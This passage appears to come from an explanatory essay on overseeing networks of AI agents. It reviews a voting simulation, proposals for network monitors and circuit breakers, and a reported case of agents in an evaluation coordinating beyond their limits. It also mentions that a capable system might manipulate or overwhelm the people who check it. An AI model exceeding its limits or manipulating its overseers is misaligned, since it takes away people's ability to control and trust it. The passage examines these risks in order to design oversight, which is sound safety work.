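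Ngo thought that a collective whose members have different goals might be less single-minded. A simulation by Jørgensen and colleagues suggests that this depends on how the group settles its differences. In the simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries wanted different levels of pollution, and each country used a voting rule to choose its level. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the outcome by treating each country as one agent. They then compared the errors in this prediction with the errors from assuming that nothing would change.

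| How each country decides | Change in prediction error |
|---|---|
| Highest total benefit to its citizens | −95% |
| Median vote | −89% |
| One citizen picked at random decides | +9% |

The first result follows almost directly from the set-up, because a country's total benefit has the same mathematical form as the goal the researchers assumed for it. The median vote result is more informative, because a group with divided goals can evidently still act as one agent if it combines them in a consistent way. But the citizens were simulated and had simple preferences, and the paper only discusses how the criterion might apply to language models.

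METR found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation acted together beyond their limits. This is evidence that they coordinated, but it is harder to establish that they had a common goal. To show that, researchers would have to change what the scorer rewards and see whether the whole group adjusts as a single agent would. The company could try this with its hundred researchers by changing what the reviewer accepts.

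### Overseeing the network as well as its members

*Distributional AGI Safety* considers the possibility that AGI will first appear as a "patchwork AGI", a network of agents, none of which has general intelligence alone. In one example, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends, and a fourth coordinates the work and writes a financial report. Testing each agent separately wouldn't show what they can do together.

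The paper therefore proposes safeguards for the network on top of safety standards for each agent. Monitors would track the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete but no member can complete alone. They would also look for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. If transactions suddenly multiplied or one group took over too much computing power, automatic circuit breakers would slow the agents down or pause them. Stopping one agent isn't enough if it has already delegated work to others, so the system would also have to track every delegated task. Outside the network, the law would settle who is liable for damage that many agents cause together.

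Like the two tests in the earlier example, these layers back one another up only if they tend to fail separately, which is less likely if they all rely on the same language model.

The paper argues that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can regulate the interactions between agents more easily than the reasoning inside one model. This is plausible as long as the agents communicate through channels that people can read. But the paper accepts that a very capable system could manipulate the people who check its actions, or give them more than they can check.

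The proposal is untested and meant for much larger networks than the company's, but the company could adopt parts of it now. It could log every message between its agents and regularly give the whole group tasks that no single agent can do. It could also practise stopping all hundred agents at once, along with any jobs they have handed to other systems.
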